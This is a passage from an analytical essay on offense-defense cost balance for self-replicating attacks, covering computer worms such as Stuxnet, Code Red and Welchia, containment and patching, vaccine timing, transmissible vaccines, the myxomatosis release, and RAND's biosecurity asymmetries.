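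The cost ratio works better when the attacker has one particular target. Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges, copied itself indiscriminately but did damage only where it found the right industrial control systems. The extra copies helped it reach the enrichment plant but did not increase the damage. It therefore makes sense to compare the cost of reaching that plant with what Iran spent to protect it.

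The cost ratio also applies to a specific pair of states, which is a problem when a replicator crosses borders. Suppose countries A and B have 500 million hosts each. A spends $4 billion to protect 80 percent of its hosts, and B protects none. On its own, A would have an R of 0.4 and be safe. If hosts in the two countries mix freely, average coverage is 40 percent, R is 1.2, and a large outbreak infects about 31 million hosts in A and 157 million in B. A's safety depends on what B spends, which a ratio comparing the attacker with A leaves out.

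If B itself released the worm, B would lose five times as many hosts as its target. Glaser and Kaufmann's condition about the losses an attacker will accept covers this case, and it matters more here than in a land war. The worm costs B very little money, but B can use it only if B is willing to accept those losses or can quietly protect its own hosts first.

Finally, the ratio assumes that the attacker chooses the scale of the attack. When R is 1.2, about 69 percent of releases die out early, and nearly all the rest infect close to 188 million hosts. An attacker who wants ten million infections can't get them just by spending less. A worm's author could try to program a limit into it, but would then depend on the limit working in every copy. Defenders don't choose the scale either, because coverage depends on the decisions of millions of separate owners. Glaser and Kaufmann, by contrast,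 assume a defender that makes the best use of its whole budget.

### What the published cyber ratios count

In *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Malone (2012) tried to measure the balance for cyberattacks by adding up what each side spends on people, hardware and software. Malone got four very different ratios.

| Comparison | Attackers' spending | Defenders' spending | Defense per dollar of attack |
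| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One low-budget attacker and one low-budget firm | $27,070 | $35,625 | $1.32 |
| Stuxnet | $4.7 million | $34.3 million | $7.30 |
| About 85,600 attackers and 5.7 million American firms | $11 billion | $1.8 trillion | $132 |
| Attacks on Estonia in 2007 | $72,000 | $30.5 million | $424 |

Malone's four figures range from 0.76 down to 0.002 when inverted to match the cost ratio, so all four favor offense. But they depend heavily on what Malone chose to count.

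In the first comparison, nearly all the spending is on wages. The attacker pays a quarter of a security specialist's salary, and the firm pays a third of a network specialist's. Matching the same attacker with a high-budget firm raises the firm's spending per attacker dollar from $1.32 to $50.

The $132 figure in Malone's thesis depends on an estimate of how many attackers there are. Malone starts from a report of 82 targeted attacks on companies per day. He applies this number, which appears to be a total, to each of the 5.7 million firms and gets 470 million attacks a day, then calculates how many people it would take to scan that many addresses. The $132 is also the average of two ratios, one for low-budget groups and one for high-budget groups. Dividing total defense cost by total offense cost gives $161. Malone concedes that $1.8 trillion seems too high for American firms' spending on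 cyber defense.

In the Estonian case, attackers flooded government, bank and news websites with traffic. Malone compares a month of botnet rental with a full year of security budgets, most of them estimated from American or industry averages. Counting only one month of defense would reduce the $424 to about $35. The rental price also leaves out most of the cost of building the botnets.

The Stuxnet cost ratio can even reverse, depending on which defensive spending is counted. Malone counts Iran's entire estimated budget for nuclear security, including guards and fences. The American nuclear agency that serves as the model spent about 0.26 percent of its budget on information security. The same share of Malone's estimate for Iran's nuclear program is $1.1 million, which would mean the attackers outspent the defenders by about four to one.

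Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, also estimates that the attackers spent more on Stuxnet than the defenders, probably hundreds of millions of dollars compared with tens of millions. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they are more believable than Malone's, which covered only ten people for four years, their computing, one test centrifuge and a markup for secrecy. Slayton (2017) explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that the main expense was intelligence about how the plant worked, much of which was not on any computer.

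Even a perfect accounting of these cases would not give Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, because Malone adds up what each side spent, and the attacker may have spent more than it needed to. The thesis also leaves out what the attacks were worth. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, and doubts that either gave much thought to costs.

### Whether defenders correct the balance themselves

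Some people think high loss ratios exaggerate the danger, because defenders spend more when more is at risk. If a $1 million worm threatens $188 billion in losses, any protection that costs less than the losses it prevents is worth buying. On this view, $188 billion is what would be lost if nobody reacted, and the real cost of the threat is closer to the price of the cheapest adequate defense.

The adjustment can be surprisingly cheap. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target with n layers of defense, each of which fails with probability p. If N attempts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one gets through every layer is

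1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Five attempts against ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time have about a 0.1 percent chance of success, and so do a million attempts against 25 such layers. Each layer the defender adds forces the attacker to multiply the number of attempts to keep the same chance. Lohn gets a similar result for attackers who learn from failure. If 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that take about 20 attempts each to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers reduces it to about two in a hundred million.

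Layers could work just as well against a replicator. Suppose each infected machine attacks 1,000 others before its owner cleans it, and each layer of defense stops half of the attacks. R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects, is then 1.95 with nine layers and 0.98 with ten. Adding the tenth layer to every machine would therefore make a worm that was nearly doubling each generation die out.

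This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and with worms they often don't. Lohn notes that a worm's attempts against a given target typically all succeed or all fail, because every copy uses the same technique. If most machines run the same software, a technique that gets past a layer on one machine will probably get past it on the others. Extra layers also cost money and make systems harder to use. They have to be in place before the worm is released, because a worm that doubles every few seconds leaves no time to add them.

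Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, looks at what happens when attackers respond to the defenders' spending. In this model the probability of a breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

where q₀ is the probability before either side invests in AI, h is how much the attacker's AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment, and s is how well that investment works in general. The remaining term, δ, is the share of the defense that still works after the attacker has adapted to it, multiplied by its initial strength. Say q₀ is 20 percent and the defender invests enough to make δds equal to 3. The probability of a breach falls to 6 percent. If the attacker's investment then doubles h and halves δ, it goes back up to 17 percent.

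Bono proves that this contest has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided the attacker's gains diminish and the defense doesn't erode too quickly. When the equilibrium is unique, spending converges to it from any starting point. This supports the idea that the balance settles, but it can settle at a point where both sides spend heavily and the attacker's spending is still more effective.

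Contagious attacks create a further problem because each owner's protection also benefits everyone else. Bono cites 2015 work by Gordon and colleagues, which found that when breaches spread, firms invest less than is best for society. In the billion-host example, suppose owners expect a one in ten chance of a large outbreak. Each will pay $10 for protection only if an outbreak would infect at least 10 percent of unprotected hosts, since the expected loss is otherwise below $10. They stop buying at about 47 percent coverage, where R is 1.05. An outbreak then infects 53 million hosts and costs $53 billion, although another $270 million of protection would have brought R down to one.

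Self-correction therefore works best when a single defender bears most of the losses and has time to respond. A navy that loses one ship to a new missile can change how it protects the others. If a worm infects most of its victims on the first day, defenders increase their spending only after most of the damage is done.

### The historical record

A related argument is that the balance between offense and defense has rarely shifted much, even when technology changed radically. Computing power has become around ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. Deaths in war per head of population have varied widely since 1400 but show little long-run trend, even though machine guns, tanks and aircraft were introduced during that period.

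War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense, since they depend on how much people will sacrifice before they give up. The amount of cybercrime is also a poor measure, because people put valuable things online only once they can protect them. Strong encryption was a big shift toward defense, and much of its effect was to bring shops and banks online, where there is now much more to steal.

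Herley observes that most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) attributes this to the economics of attacking large numbers of people. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. This explanation assumes that each victim adds to the attacker's costs and that the attacker wants a profit, so it hardly applies to a replicator whose author wants to cause damage.

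A short record is also weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of a catastrophic release were 1 percent a year, there would be a 61 percent chance of going 50 years without one. If each release caused $188 billion in losses, the average loss would still be almost $1.9 billion a year. The history is good evidence against frequent disasters, and it should make people skeptical of claims that each new technology will upset the balance.

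### The cost of the first working replicator

The strongest objection is that the fixed cost may be the real barrier. In the billion-host example, the worm costs $1 million. If it cost $500 million, the loss ratio with an R of 2 would fall from 800,000 to 1,600. The attack would still do far more damage than it cost, but only governments and a few very rich organizations could afford it. Slayton's work on Stuxnet suggests that costs of this size are realistic when the attacker wants a precise physical effect. For worms in general, the main expense may be finding a way into other people's machines.

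Ordinary cost analysis is still useful despite this objection, because whether an attacker can afford a replicator depends mostly on F. A defender who raises F from $1 million to $500 million makes the attack unaffordable for most people who might want to try it.

But F can fall quickly after the first attack. Malone points out that using a cyber weapon doesn't use it up, so its owner can keep it or improve it. Others can also study a released worm and adapt it for a fraction of the original cost. Defenders can raise F again by fixing the flaws the worm used, which forces the next attacker to find new ones. Bono takes the fixed cost of adopting AI for attacks to be roughly zero today, but that is the cost of starting to use available tools. Building a working replicator may still be expensive.

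A high F also does not limit the damage once someone has paid it. A $500 million worm released when R is 1.2 infects 188 million hosts, as many as a $1 million worm does, and a second release costs another $1,000.

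## How defenders race the spread or prevent it

### The price of delay

Once a replicator with R above one is loose, the damage depends on how quickly defenders respond. Suppose D copies are active when defenders detect the attack, an effective countermeasure takes another T days, and the number of copies doubles every d days. (T here is the part of the response delay that comes after detection, not the generation time.) The countermeasure then has to deal with

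D × 2^(T/d)

copies. With 1,000 copies at detection and a doubling time of five days, a response that takes thirty days meets 64,000 copies, and one that takes sixty days meets about 4.1 million. The first month of delay adds 63,000 copies and the second adds about 4 million.

Earlier detection, faster response and slower spread all reduce the number of doublings in this formula. Defenders can cut the final count from 4.1 million copies to 64,000 by responding in thirty days instead of sixty, by slowing the spread so that doubling takes ten days instead of five, or by detecting the attack at 16 copies instead of 1,000. If the generation time is five days, slowing the spread that much means lowering R from 2 to about 1.41, so a 29 percent cut in contacts has the same effect as finishing the countermeasure a month sooner.

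Defenders who deal with copies one at a time soon fall behind. Suppose repair teams can clean 10,000 machines a day and a worm doubles every five days. The teams can contain an outbreak of up to about 72,000 machines, because that many copies add about 10,000 more each day. Doubling the number of teams doubles this limit, but the worm needs only five more days to reach it. If the defenders add another 10,000 machines to their daily capacity every five days, they have seven times their original capacity after thirty days, but an unchecked worm has grown 64-fold by then.

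The formula overstates the number of copies once hosts begin to run out. By that time, though, the defenders have mostly lost the race.

### How fast a network has to react to a worm

After the Code Red worm of July 2001, it took sixteen days for most owners of vulnerable machines to fix the flaw that the worm used, and thousands still had not done so six weeks later. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues therefore studied containment, which means blocking traffic between infected and vulnerable machines. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among 4.3 billion internet addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it found. They counted containment as successful if, with 95 percent certainty, the worm had infected no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable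 machines after 24 hours.

The study compares two strategies. Blacklisting drops all traffic from machines that defenders have identified as infected. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. In the ideal case, where every machine takes part and learns of each infection at the same moment, blacklisting works if it reacts in less than 20 minutes, and content filtering if it reacts in less than two hours.

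The limit is 20 minutes because an infected machine, making ten tries a second, needs just under 20 minutes on average to find a vulnerable one. A blacklist that blocks the infected machine sooner keeps R below one. Moore and colleagues add that with any longer reaction time the worm will eventually infect every vulnerable machine, which seems too pessimistic. If the blacklist takes 30 minutes to react, R is 1.5, and by the standard formula for outbreak size the worm would infect 58 percent of vulnerable machines.

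With content filtering, the worm spreads freely until the filters start and then stops completely. The number of copies doubles about every 14 minutes, so one copy becomes roughly 400 in two hours. An outbreak that by chance spreads faster might reach several times that number and still stay below the limit of 3,600.

Faster worms shorten these times roughly in proportion. If each infected machine tries 100 addresses a second, defenders have to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting, or 18 with content filtering, to keep the worm to 10 percent of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, they have 2 minutes with content filtering. Another proposal of the time, throttling, limits how often a machine can contact addresses that are new to it. If every machine had it, a worm would still spread exponentially, but up to ten times more slowly, giving defenders up to ten times as long to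 react.

These results assume every machine takes part. In a more realistic version, the 100 best-connected internet providers filter the traffic crossing their networks, which covers about 99 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm that tries 100 addresses a second still infects at least 18 percent of the machines within a day, even if the filters react in under a second. A fast reaction can't make up for gaps in coverage when R is this high. Without any filters, each infected machine could find about 700 vulnerable ones in a day, so leaving 1 percent of paths open still lets it find about seven.

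The simulated worm picks addresses at random, which wastes nearly all of its attempts. A worm with a list of vulnerable machines would leave defenders even less time, so these figures are closer to minimum requirements than to forecasts.

### What a faster vaccine would have done

For pathogens, the best-known attempt to speed up the response is the 100 Days Mission. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed it in 2021. The goal is to have a vaccine available within 100 days of recognizing a new threat, about a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took.

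Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many deaths earlier vaccination would have prevented in the last pandemic. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, leaving out China. They then moved the start of vaccination to April 20, 2020, 232 days earlier than it began, and kept each country's rollout at the same pace. In the model, the earlier start prevents 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57 percent of all excess deaths in that period.

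According to the delay formula, 232 days at a doubling time of five days would allow 46 doublings, more than enough to infect everyone on Earth. A vaccine that arrived in December 2020 could still save many lives because restrictions on travel, work and schooling had slowed the spread. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccination saved 14.4 million lives in its first year, based on officially reported deaths.

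Restrictions also do a lot of harm, so countries might use an earlier vaccine to end them sooner. In one of Barnsley and colleagues' scenarios, governments lift all restrictions within two months of reaching a vaccination target. The faster vaccine then prevents 5.76 million deaths instead of 8.33 million, and countries spend an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions.

Developing a vaccine faster is only part of the response. Vaccination starts on day 100 in the model, but most people get their doses much later. If manufacturers could also meet demand from the start and every country reached at least 40 percent coverage in the first year, deaths prevented would rise to 11.01 million. The mission also doesn't help with detection. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* counts from January 10, 2020, when the virus's genome became public and the virus was already spreading.

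The estimate of 8.33 million depends on people and the virus behaving much as they did. With a vaccine on the way, people might have taken more care or less, and a variant that evades immunity might have evolved earlier. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the published range of 7.70 to 8.68 million, but the benefit would probably still have been in the millions. CEPI paid for the study, although the researchers chose the design and scenarios.

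### Why spread before symptoms defeats isolation

Until a vaccine is ready, defenders can isolate sick people, but this works only if most of the spread happens after symptoms appear. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, use θ for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them. Perfect isolation at the first symptom prevents everything else, so it leaves a reproduction number of R × θ. It can therefore stop an outbreak by itself only if θ is below 1/R. If isolation prevents only a share ε of the transmission after symptoms begin, the remaining reproduction number is

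R × (1 − ε + ε × θ)

The table applies this formula to the highest values in the study's estimates for four diseases (for SARS, those from the Hong Kong outbreak).

| Disease | R without control | Share of spread before symptoms | R with perfect isolation | R with 90% isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS | 4 | 11% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Smallpox | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Pandemic influenza | 21 | 50% | 10.5 | 11.6 |
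| HIV | 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The influenza row is an extreme case, because the R of 21 is an upper bound from an outbreak at a boys' boarding school. If R were 2, perfect isolation would reduce it to between 0.6 and 1.0. In practice, people with influenza become ill about two days after infection and are infectious for only three or four days, so health workers would have very little time to act.

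Delays in isolating people have the same effect as a higher θ. During the Hong Kong SARS outbreak, patients typically went to the hospital two days or more after falling ill. This delay did less harm than it might have because the amount of virus in SARS patients peaked five to ten days after symptoms began. Tracing and quarantining a patient's contacts can make up for some of the delay. Fraser and colleagues predict that tracing and quarantine would also control smallpox where isolation alone might fail.

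COVID-19 was much harder to contain than SARS. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (2020) cites an estimate that between a third and a half of transmission came from people who had not yet developed symptoms. If R is 3, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would leave it between 1 and 1.5. The paper also points out that θ changes during an outbreak, because as isolation of sick people improves, a larger share of the remaining spread comes from people with few symptoms. A θ measured late in an outbreak therefore can't be combined with an R measured at the beginning.

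Isolation still helps against silent spread if R is just above one. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* (2025) simulates human outbreaks of bird flu in which R is 1.1 and 40 percent of infections cause no symptoms. Tracing 40 percent of contacts and having those with symptoms self-isolate reduces the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10.

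Worms can also evade detection by spreading slowly. Li and Knickerbocker note that detectors often look for unusually frequent suspicious connections, and that a slow worm can make too few to trigger them.

### How much coverage prevents an outbreak

Defenders can avoid the race altogether by protecting enough hosts in advance. If a share c of hosts is immune and contacts are random, only a share 1 − c of each copy's contacts reach a vulnerable host. The reproduction number falls to R × (1 − c), which is below one when

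c > 1 − 1/R

This threshold coverage is 50 percent when R is 2, 67 percent when R is 3, 83 percent when R is 6 and 90 percent when R is 10.

Imperfect protection raises the threshold. If a vaccine or patch works for only a share e of the hosts that have it, coverage must exceed (1 − 1/R) / e. If e is 80 percent and R is 2, the threshold rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. If R is 6, it would be 104 percent, so even universal coverage would not stop an outbreak.

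Protection can reduce both the chance of catching an infection and the chance of passing it on, and the two effects multiply. If it halves each chance, a protected host contributes a quarter as much to the spread as an unprotected one, so e is 75 percent. A vaccine that prevents severe illness without reducing transmission has an e of zero, even if it saves many lives. If protection wears off, defenders have to renew it just to maintain coverage.

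Coverage below the threshold still slows the attack. Suppose R is 3 and the generation time is five days, so the number of copies doubles about every three days. Protecting half of the hosts lowers R to 1.5 and lengthens the doubling time to about eight and a half days. In thirty days, the number of copies would double more than nine times in an unprotected population, but only three to four times in the half-protected one. Partial protection can therefore give a fast response enough time to stop an attack that neither would have stopped alone.

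### Which costs grow with the number of attacks

Isolation, contact tracing and cleaning machines all cost more as infections increase. When a replicator's R is above one, defenders' costs grow as fast as the attack does, while the attacker pays nothing more. The cost of protection put in place beforehand depends mostly on the number of hosts, so defenders can at least calculate it in advance.

Once a person is vaccinated or a machine is patched, resisting the hundredth exposure costs no more than resisting the first. But immunity is usually specific to one pathogen or software flaw, so defenders have to pay again for each new one. Barriers such as firewalls and air filters can also work against new attacks. Each host or building needs its own, but Lohn's model of layered defenses suggests that the cost of these barriers rises only slowly with the number of attempted attacks.

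The cost of host diversity depends on how many different designs someone has to build and maintain. Suppose a worm would have an R of 4 if all machines ran the same software. If five equally common systems are in use and the worm can infect only one of them, R falls to 0.8. An attacker who finds flaws in two of the systems can raise R to 1.6, but has to pay for the second flaw. Diversity therefore raises the attacker's fixed cost as well as lowering R. It also gives defenders more work, because they have five systems to patch.

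Each boundary between compartments costs money, and compartments make normal communication or travel less convenient. But they can limit the loss even when R is far above one inside a compartment. If there are 100 compartments, an outbreak in one will tend to spread through the rest unless its chance of crossing to each of the other 99 is below about 1 percent, so that it reaches fewer than one other compartment on average.

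None of these defenses is always the cheapest. For a rare threat to a billion hosts, protecting every host might cost more than the attack would, and guarding a few boundaries well could be a better investment.

### The free-rider problem

Owners tend to buy too little protection against contagious attacks because much of the benefit goes to other people, which economists call a free-rider problem. In the earlier example with a billion hosts, raising coverage from 20 to 40 percent prevents about 1.6 infections in a large outbreak for each newly protected host. The reduction in the owner's own risk accounts for only about 0.5 of those infections, so other people get roughly 70 percent of the benefit.

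One solution is to have fewer organizations do the filtering. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, filters at the 100 best-connected internet providers worked much better than filters at half of all customer networks, a group of more than 5,000. The providers carry other networks' traffic, so each filter protects many customers who haven't installed their own. It is also easier to negotiate with 100 companies than with 5,000, although the providers still have a free-rider problem.

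Governments can also require protection or pay for it. Paying makes more sense when people are willing to protect themselves but lack the means. Barnsley and colleagues note that by the end of 2021, more than 40 countries had failed to reach the 20 percent coverage that COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing program, aimed for. Shortages and weak health systems contributed much more to this shortfall than free riding did.

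### Patches and vaccine designs

Defenders can also use countermeasures that are cheap to copy. A software patch costs money to write and test, but copying it costs almost nothing. The same is true of a vaccine design, which researchers can send around the world in seconds. Much like the attack, such a defense has a fixed cost and hardly any marginal cost.

The main expense is getting the countermeasure into each host. Somebody has to manufacture, transport and inject vaccine doses. Patches don't need manufacturing, but they can break other software, so careful organizations test them before installing them.

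In July 2003, Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in Windows that the Blaster worm began to exploit on August 11. A second worm, Welchia, used the same flaw a week later. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that the Internal Revenue Service had automated tools for testing and installing the patch but didn't finish before Welchia arrived. The Department of Veterans Affairs had ordered its staff a month earlier to install the patch, but many systems remained vulnerable. The US Navy was still testing the patch. "We were erring on the side of caution," an officer says in Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The caution was reasonable because earlier patches had caused problems.

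### Worms that fight worms

Welchia was a defensive replicator, meaning a countermeasure that spreads by copying itself. It entered machines through the flaw that Blaster used, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, so nobody had to persuade the machines' owners to act.

Welchia did more harm than Blaster on some networks. It slowed web services on 50,000 Navy computers almost to a standstill, although the Navy's antivirus software had protected them from Blaster. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* attributes the slowdown to many machines downloading the patch at once. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, attribute it to a faulty scanner that flooded networks with traffic as the worm searched for new targets. The second explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for trouble on networks where few machines had yet started a download. Welchia also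 opened a back door on the machines it infected, so Weaver and Ellis think the patching was really meant to keep competitors out.

A better-designed defensive worm would still start late. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, Weaver and Ellis released a defensive worm after a malicious one had infected just 30. Both spread at the same speed, and neither could take over a machine the other had already reached. The defensive worm typically saved less than 3 percent of the machines. Because both populations double at the same rate, the malicious worm keeps its lead of about 30 to 1 until no vulnerable machines are left. Even releasing both worms at the same moment saves only half of the machines.

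At the speed in that simulation, the malicious worm reaches 30 machines in about four minutes. Defenders could respond that quickly only if they prepared their own worm in advance and released it automatically. The best detection systems at the time gave a false alarm about once a day, and each one would have released the defenders' worm for no reason.

Defenders also can't easily recall a worm. *Benevolent Worms* (Schneier, 2005) points out that automatic software distribution sometimes breaks hundreds of machines at once, and that administrators can't shut down a self-propagating fix when they discover such a problem. In most countries, infecting someone else's computer is a crime whatever the intention. If a government's defensive worm damaged computers abroad, the affected country might treat it as an attack.

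Patch-management software is a better option than a defensive worm for machines that defenders control. It sends updates to every enrolled machine and no others, and it can be faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for targets. But it can't help unenrolled machines, which are the ones people usually propose defensive worms for.

### Transmissible vaccines

The case for a defensive replicator is stronger with wild animals, since they can't be enrolled in a vaccination program. *Optimizing the delivery of self-disseminating vaccines in fluctuating wildlife populations* (2023) explains that vaccine baits have controlled rabies in foxes and raccoons, but that getting them to enough animals to eliminate a disease is difficult and expensive. A transmissible vaccine would spread from one animal to the next. Researchers have already developed one to protect rabbits against myxomatosis.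 According to National Geographic's *The controversial quest to make a contagious vaccine*, others are working on similar vaccines for Ebola, bovine tuberculosis and Lassa fever.

*Controlling epidemics with transmissible vaccines* (Nuismer, May and colleagues, 2018) models a vaccine with an R of 0.9. It dies out when people stop distributing it, but each dose can eventually protect up to ten hosts while most of the population is still susceptible. The model assumes random mixing, perfect lifelong immunity and no evolution of the vaccine. The table compares the transmissible vaccine with an ordinary one that people distribute at the same rate.

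| R of the pathogen | Time to reach threshold coverage, compared with an ordinary vaccine | Share infected if vaccination starts with the epidemic: ordinary vaccine | Share infected: transmissible vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 58% | 58% | 31% |
| 3 | 46% | 84% | 74% |
| 6 | 39% | 96% | 94% |

A vaccine's ability to spread helps most against the most contagious pathogens when there is time to prepare, but it helps least against them once an epidemic has begun, because they infect nearly everyone before the vaccine can spread. A transmissible vaccine is therefore mainly a way to reach threshold coverage before an epidemic begins.

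The main danger is that the vaccine evolves after release, as the oral polio vaccine has done. Nuismer and colleagues argue that a newer design should avoid this danger by inserting a gene from the target pathogen into a harmless virus that has long lived in the same host. They expect the main problem to be loss of the inserted gene, which would make the vaccine useless but not dangerous.

Other researchers doubt that anyone can predict this well enough. King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022) describes a paper in *Science*, led by Filippa Lentzos, which warns that a release could have irreversible consequences for wildlife and people. The Max Planck Society's *Animal vaccines with self-spreading viruses* adds that virologists have long expected many engineered changes to viral genomes to be unstable in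 the environment. They worry that a virus could become virulent again or move into species that its designers never tested.

The safer design probably reduces the risk of repeating the polio problem, but laboratory work can cover only a small part of what might happen in the wild. *Design of field trials for the evaluation of transmissible vaccines in animal populations* (2025) proposes measuring the benefits and watching for unwanted evolution in the same trial. It predicts that a strongly transmissible vaccine with 80 percent efficacy would reduce infections by 41 percent compared with an ordinary vaccine, and a weakly transmissible one by 25 percent. The weakly transmissible vaccine may still be the better choice, because even a trial releases the vaccine into the wild, where a weakly transmissible one is more likely to die out if something goes wrong.

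## Pathogens

### A virus released on a single estate

Myxomatosis, the disease that the transmissible rabbit vaccine protects against, reached Europe's wild rabbits in June 1952, when a landowner at Maillebois in northwestern France infected two of them with myxoma virus to reduce their numbers on the estate. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that the virus spread across Western Europe, with the first outbreak in Britain reported in October 1953. The wild rabbit population fell by an estimated 90 to 95 percent in France and 99 percent in Britain. Bartrip's history *Myxomatosis* (2008) estimates that tens of millions of rabbits died in Britain in the first year.

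In its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, the virus causes little more than a skin growth. European rabbits had no resistance to it. The original Australian strain, which scientists had released two years earlier, killed 99.8 percent of infected rabbits, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, and the French strain was about as lethal.

The landowner's effort was tiny by comparison. Even if the release had cost the equivalent of $10,000, that would be a fiftieth of a cent for each of 50 million dead rabbits. The release would have cost the same if the virus had died out on the estate.

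The results also had little to do with what the landowner wanted. Breeders who raised rabbits for meat and fur suffered badly, and strenuous efforts to stop the spread failed. But wild rabbits eat crops, so many farmers welcomed the disease. Niall (1956), in *Country Life*, recalls stories of English farmers who offered considerable sums for infected rabbits and traveled long distances to get them. Kerr and colleagues consider the introduction into Britain clearly deliberate, while Bartrip identifies someone who may have brought the disease from France. A loss ratio for this release would depend on whose losses it counted, because the disease harmed breeders but benefited some farmers.

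The amount of harm therefore did not depend on how much the landowner spent, but it did depend partly on other people's efforts to carry the virus further. The virus also had favorable conditions, including dense populations without immunity and fleas that could transmit it all year round.

The successful release alone makes the attack seem easier than it was. Earlier attempts to establish the virus in Europe and Australia had failed. Between March and November 1950, Australian scientists infected wild rabbits at five sites, but the virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, much as they expected. It reappeared in December and spread through much of southeastern Australia. The same small effort could produce nothing or a continental epidemic, and the scientists could not tell which they had produced.

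### How the virus and the rabbits evolved

The virus soon became less lethal. The most lethal strains killed rabbits before many insects could pick up the virus, just as a computer worm fails if it crashes its hosts too early. Rabbits' immune systems quickly controlled the mildest strains, so strains in between spread best. In Britain, a weakened strain appeared about a year after the first outbreak. In France, researchers did not isolate one until April 1955, nearly three years after the release, although they may have missed earlier ones. By 1962, 64 percent of 222 British samples were in the middle grade of a five-grade scale of lethality.

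The rabbits also evolved resistance. At Lake Urana in Australia, researchers took rabbits from each new generation and infected them with the same test strain. The death rate fell from 90 percent to 26 percent over seven annual epidemics. Resistance developed more slowly in Britain, but by 1976 nearly 80 percent of the rabbits from one location survived a strain of moderate lethality. *Myxomatose* (2019) reports that rabbits in France, Australia and Britain separately evolved the same genetic mechanisms of resistance.

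This history is poor evidence that new diseases become mild by themselves, although people sometimes cite it that way. For rabbits, the adjustment came after most of the population had died, and it relied on a generation time of about a year. Seven human generations would take nearly two centuries. The virus also did not keep getting milder. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways* describes Australian strains from the 1990s that caused an immune collapse, some of which killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had. The paper interprets this as an adaptation to the rabbits' growing resistance.

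### RAND's five asymmetries

Myxoma is a single case, and rabbits, unlike people, could not develop a vaccine or isolate themselves to avoid infection. In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND examined more generally whether biology favors attackers. They identified five asymmetries, four of which favor attack, and concluded that attackers currently have the advantage. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post about the report, summarizes the reasoning.

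Speed favors the attacker because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same point in arguing that society should restrict access to technology that favors attack. This advantage exists only when R is above one, and only against defenses that people start preparing after the release, unlike respirators they already have, which work on the first day.

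Cost also favors the attacker in RAND's analysis. Synthesizing a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response systems cost billions, some of it every year. This comparison is the weakest of the set because it counts only one item in the attacker's budget but nearly everything the defender buys. It leaves out the cost of the attacker's expertise and failed attempts. Most of the defender's spending also protects against natural diseases, so it would be worthwhile even if nobody ever attacked.

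The third advantage is that an attacker needs only one of the more than 1,500 known human pathogens and can choose when and where to use it. A defender who relies on a separate vaccine for each pathogen can hardly keep up. But many of these pathogens do not spread from person to person, and those that do have only a few ways into the body. Clean air protects against many of them at once.

Attackers can also try again after a failed experiment, whereas a single pathogen that gets past the defenses could cause a catastrophe. The difference is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because every attempt carries some risk of discovery, and even after a successful release, the pathogen may die out by chance or meet an effective response.

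The remaining asymmetry favors defense. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better facilities than attackers, and they can share their work openly, while attackers have to work in secret. RAND expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to get.

The five factors differ in importance, so counting four against one does not measure the balance. If lack of access to skills and equipment stops nearly everyone who might want to attack, that factor could outweigh the other four for now. The list is more useful for showing what a defender could change. For example, cleaner indoor air would reduce the attacker's advantages in speed and choice even if vaccines did not improve.

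### The defender's bill for COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic gives a rough idea of how much a pathogen can cost a defender. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, with a little under half of that in lost output and the rest in deaths and damaged health. They assumed that the country would contain the virus by the fall of 2021, which turned out to be optimistic.

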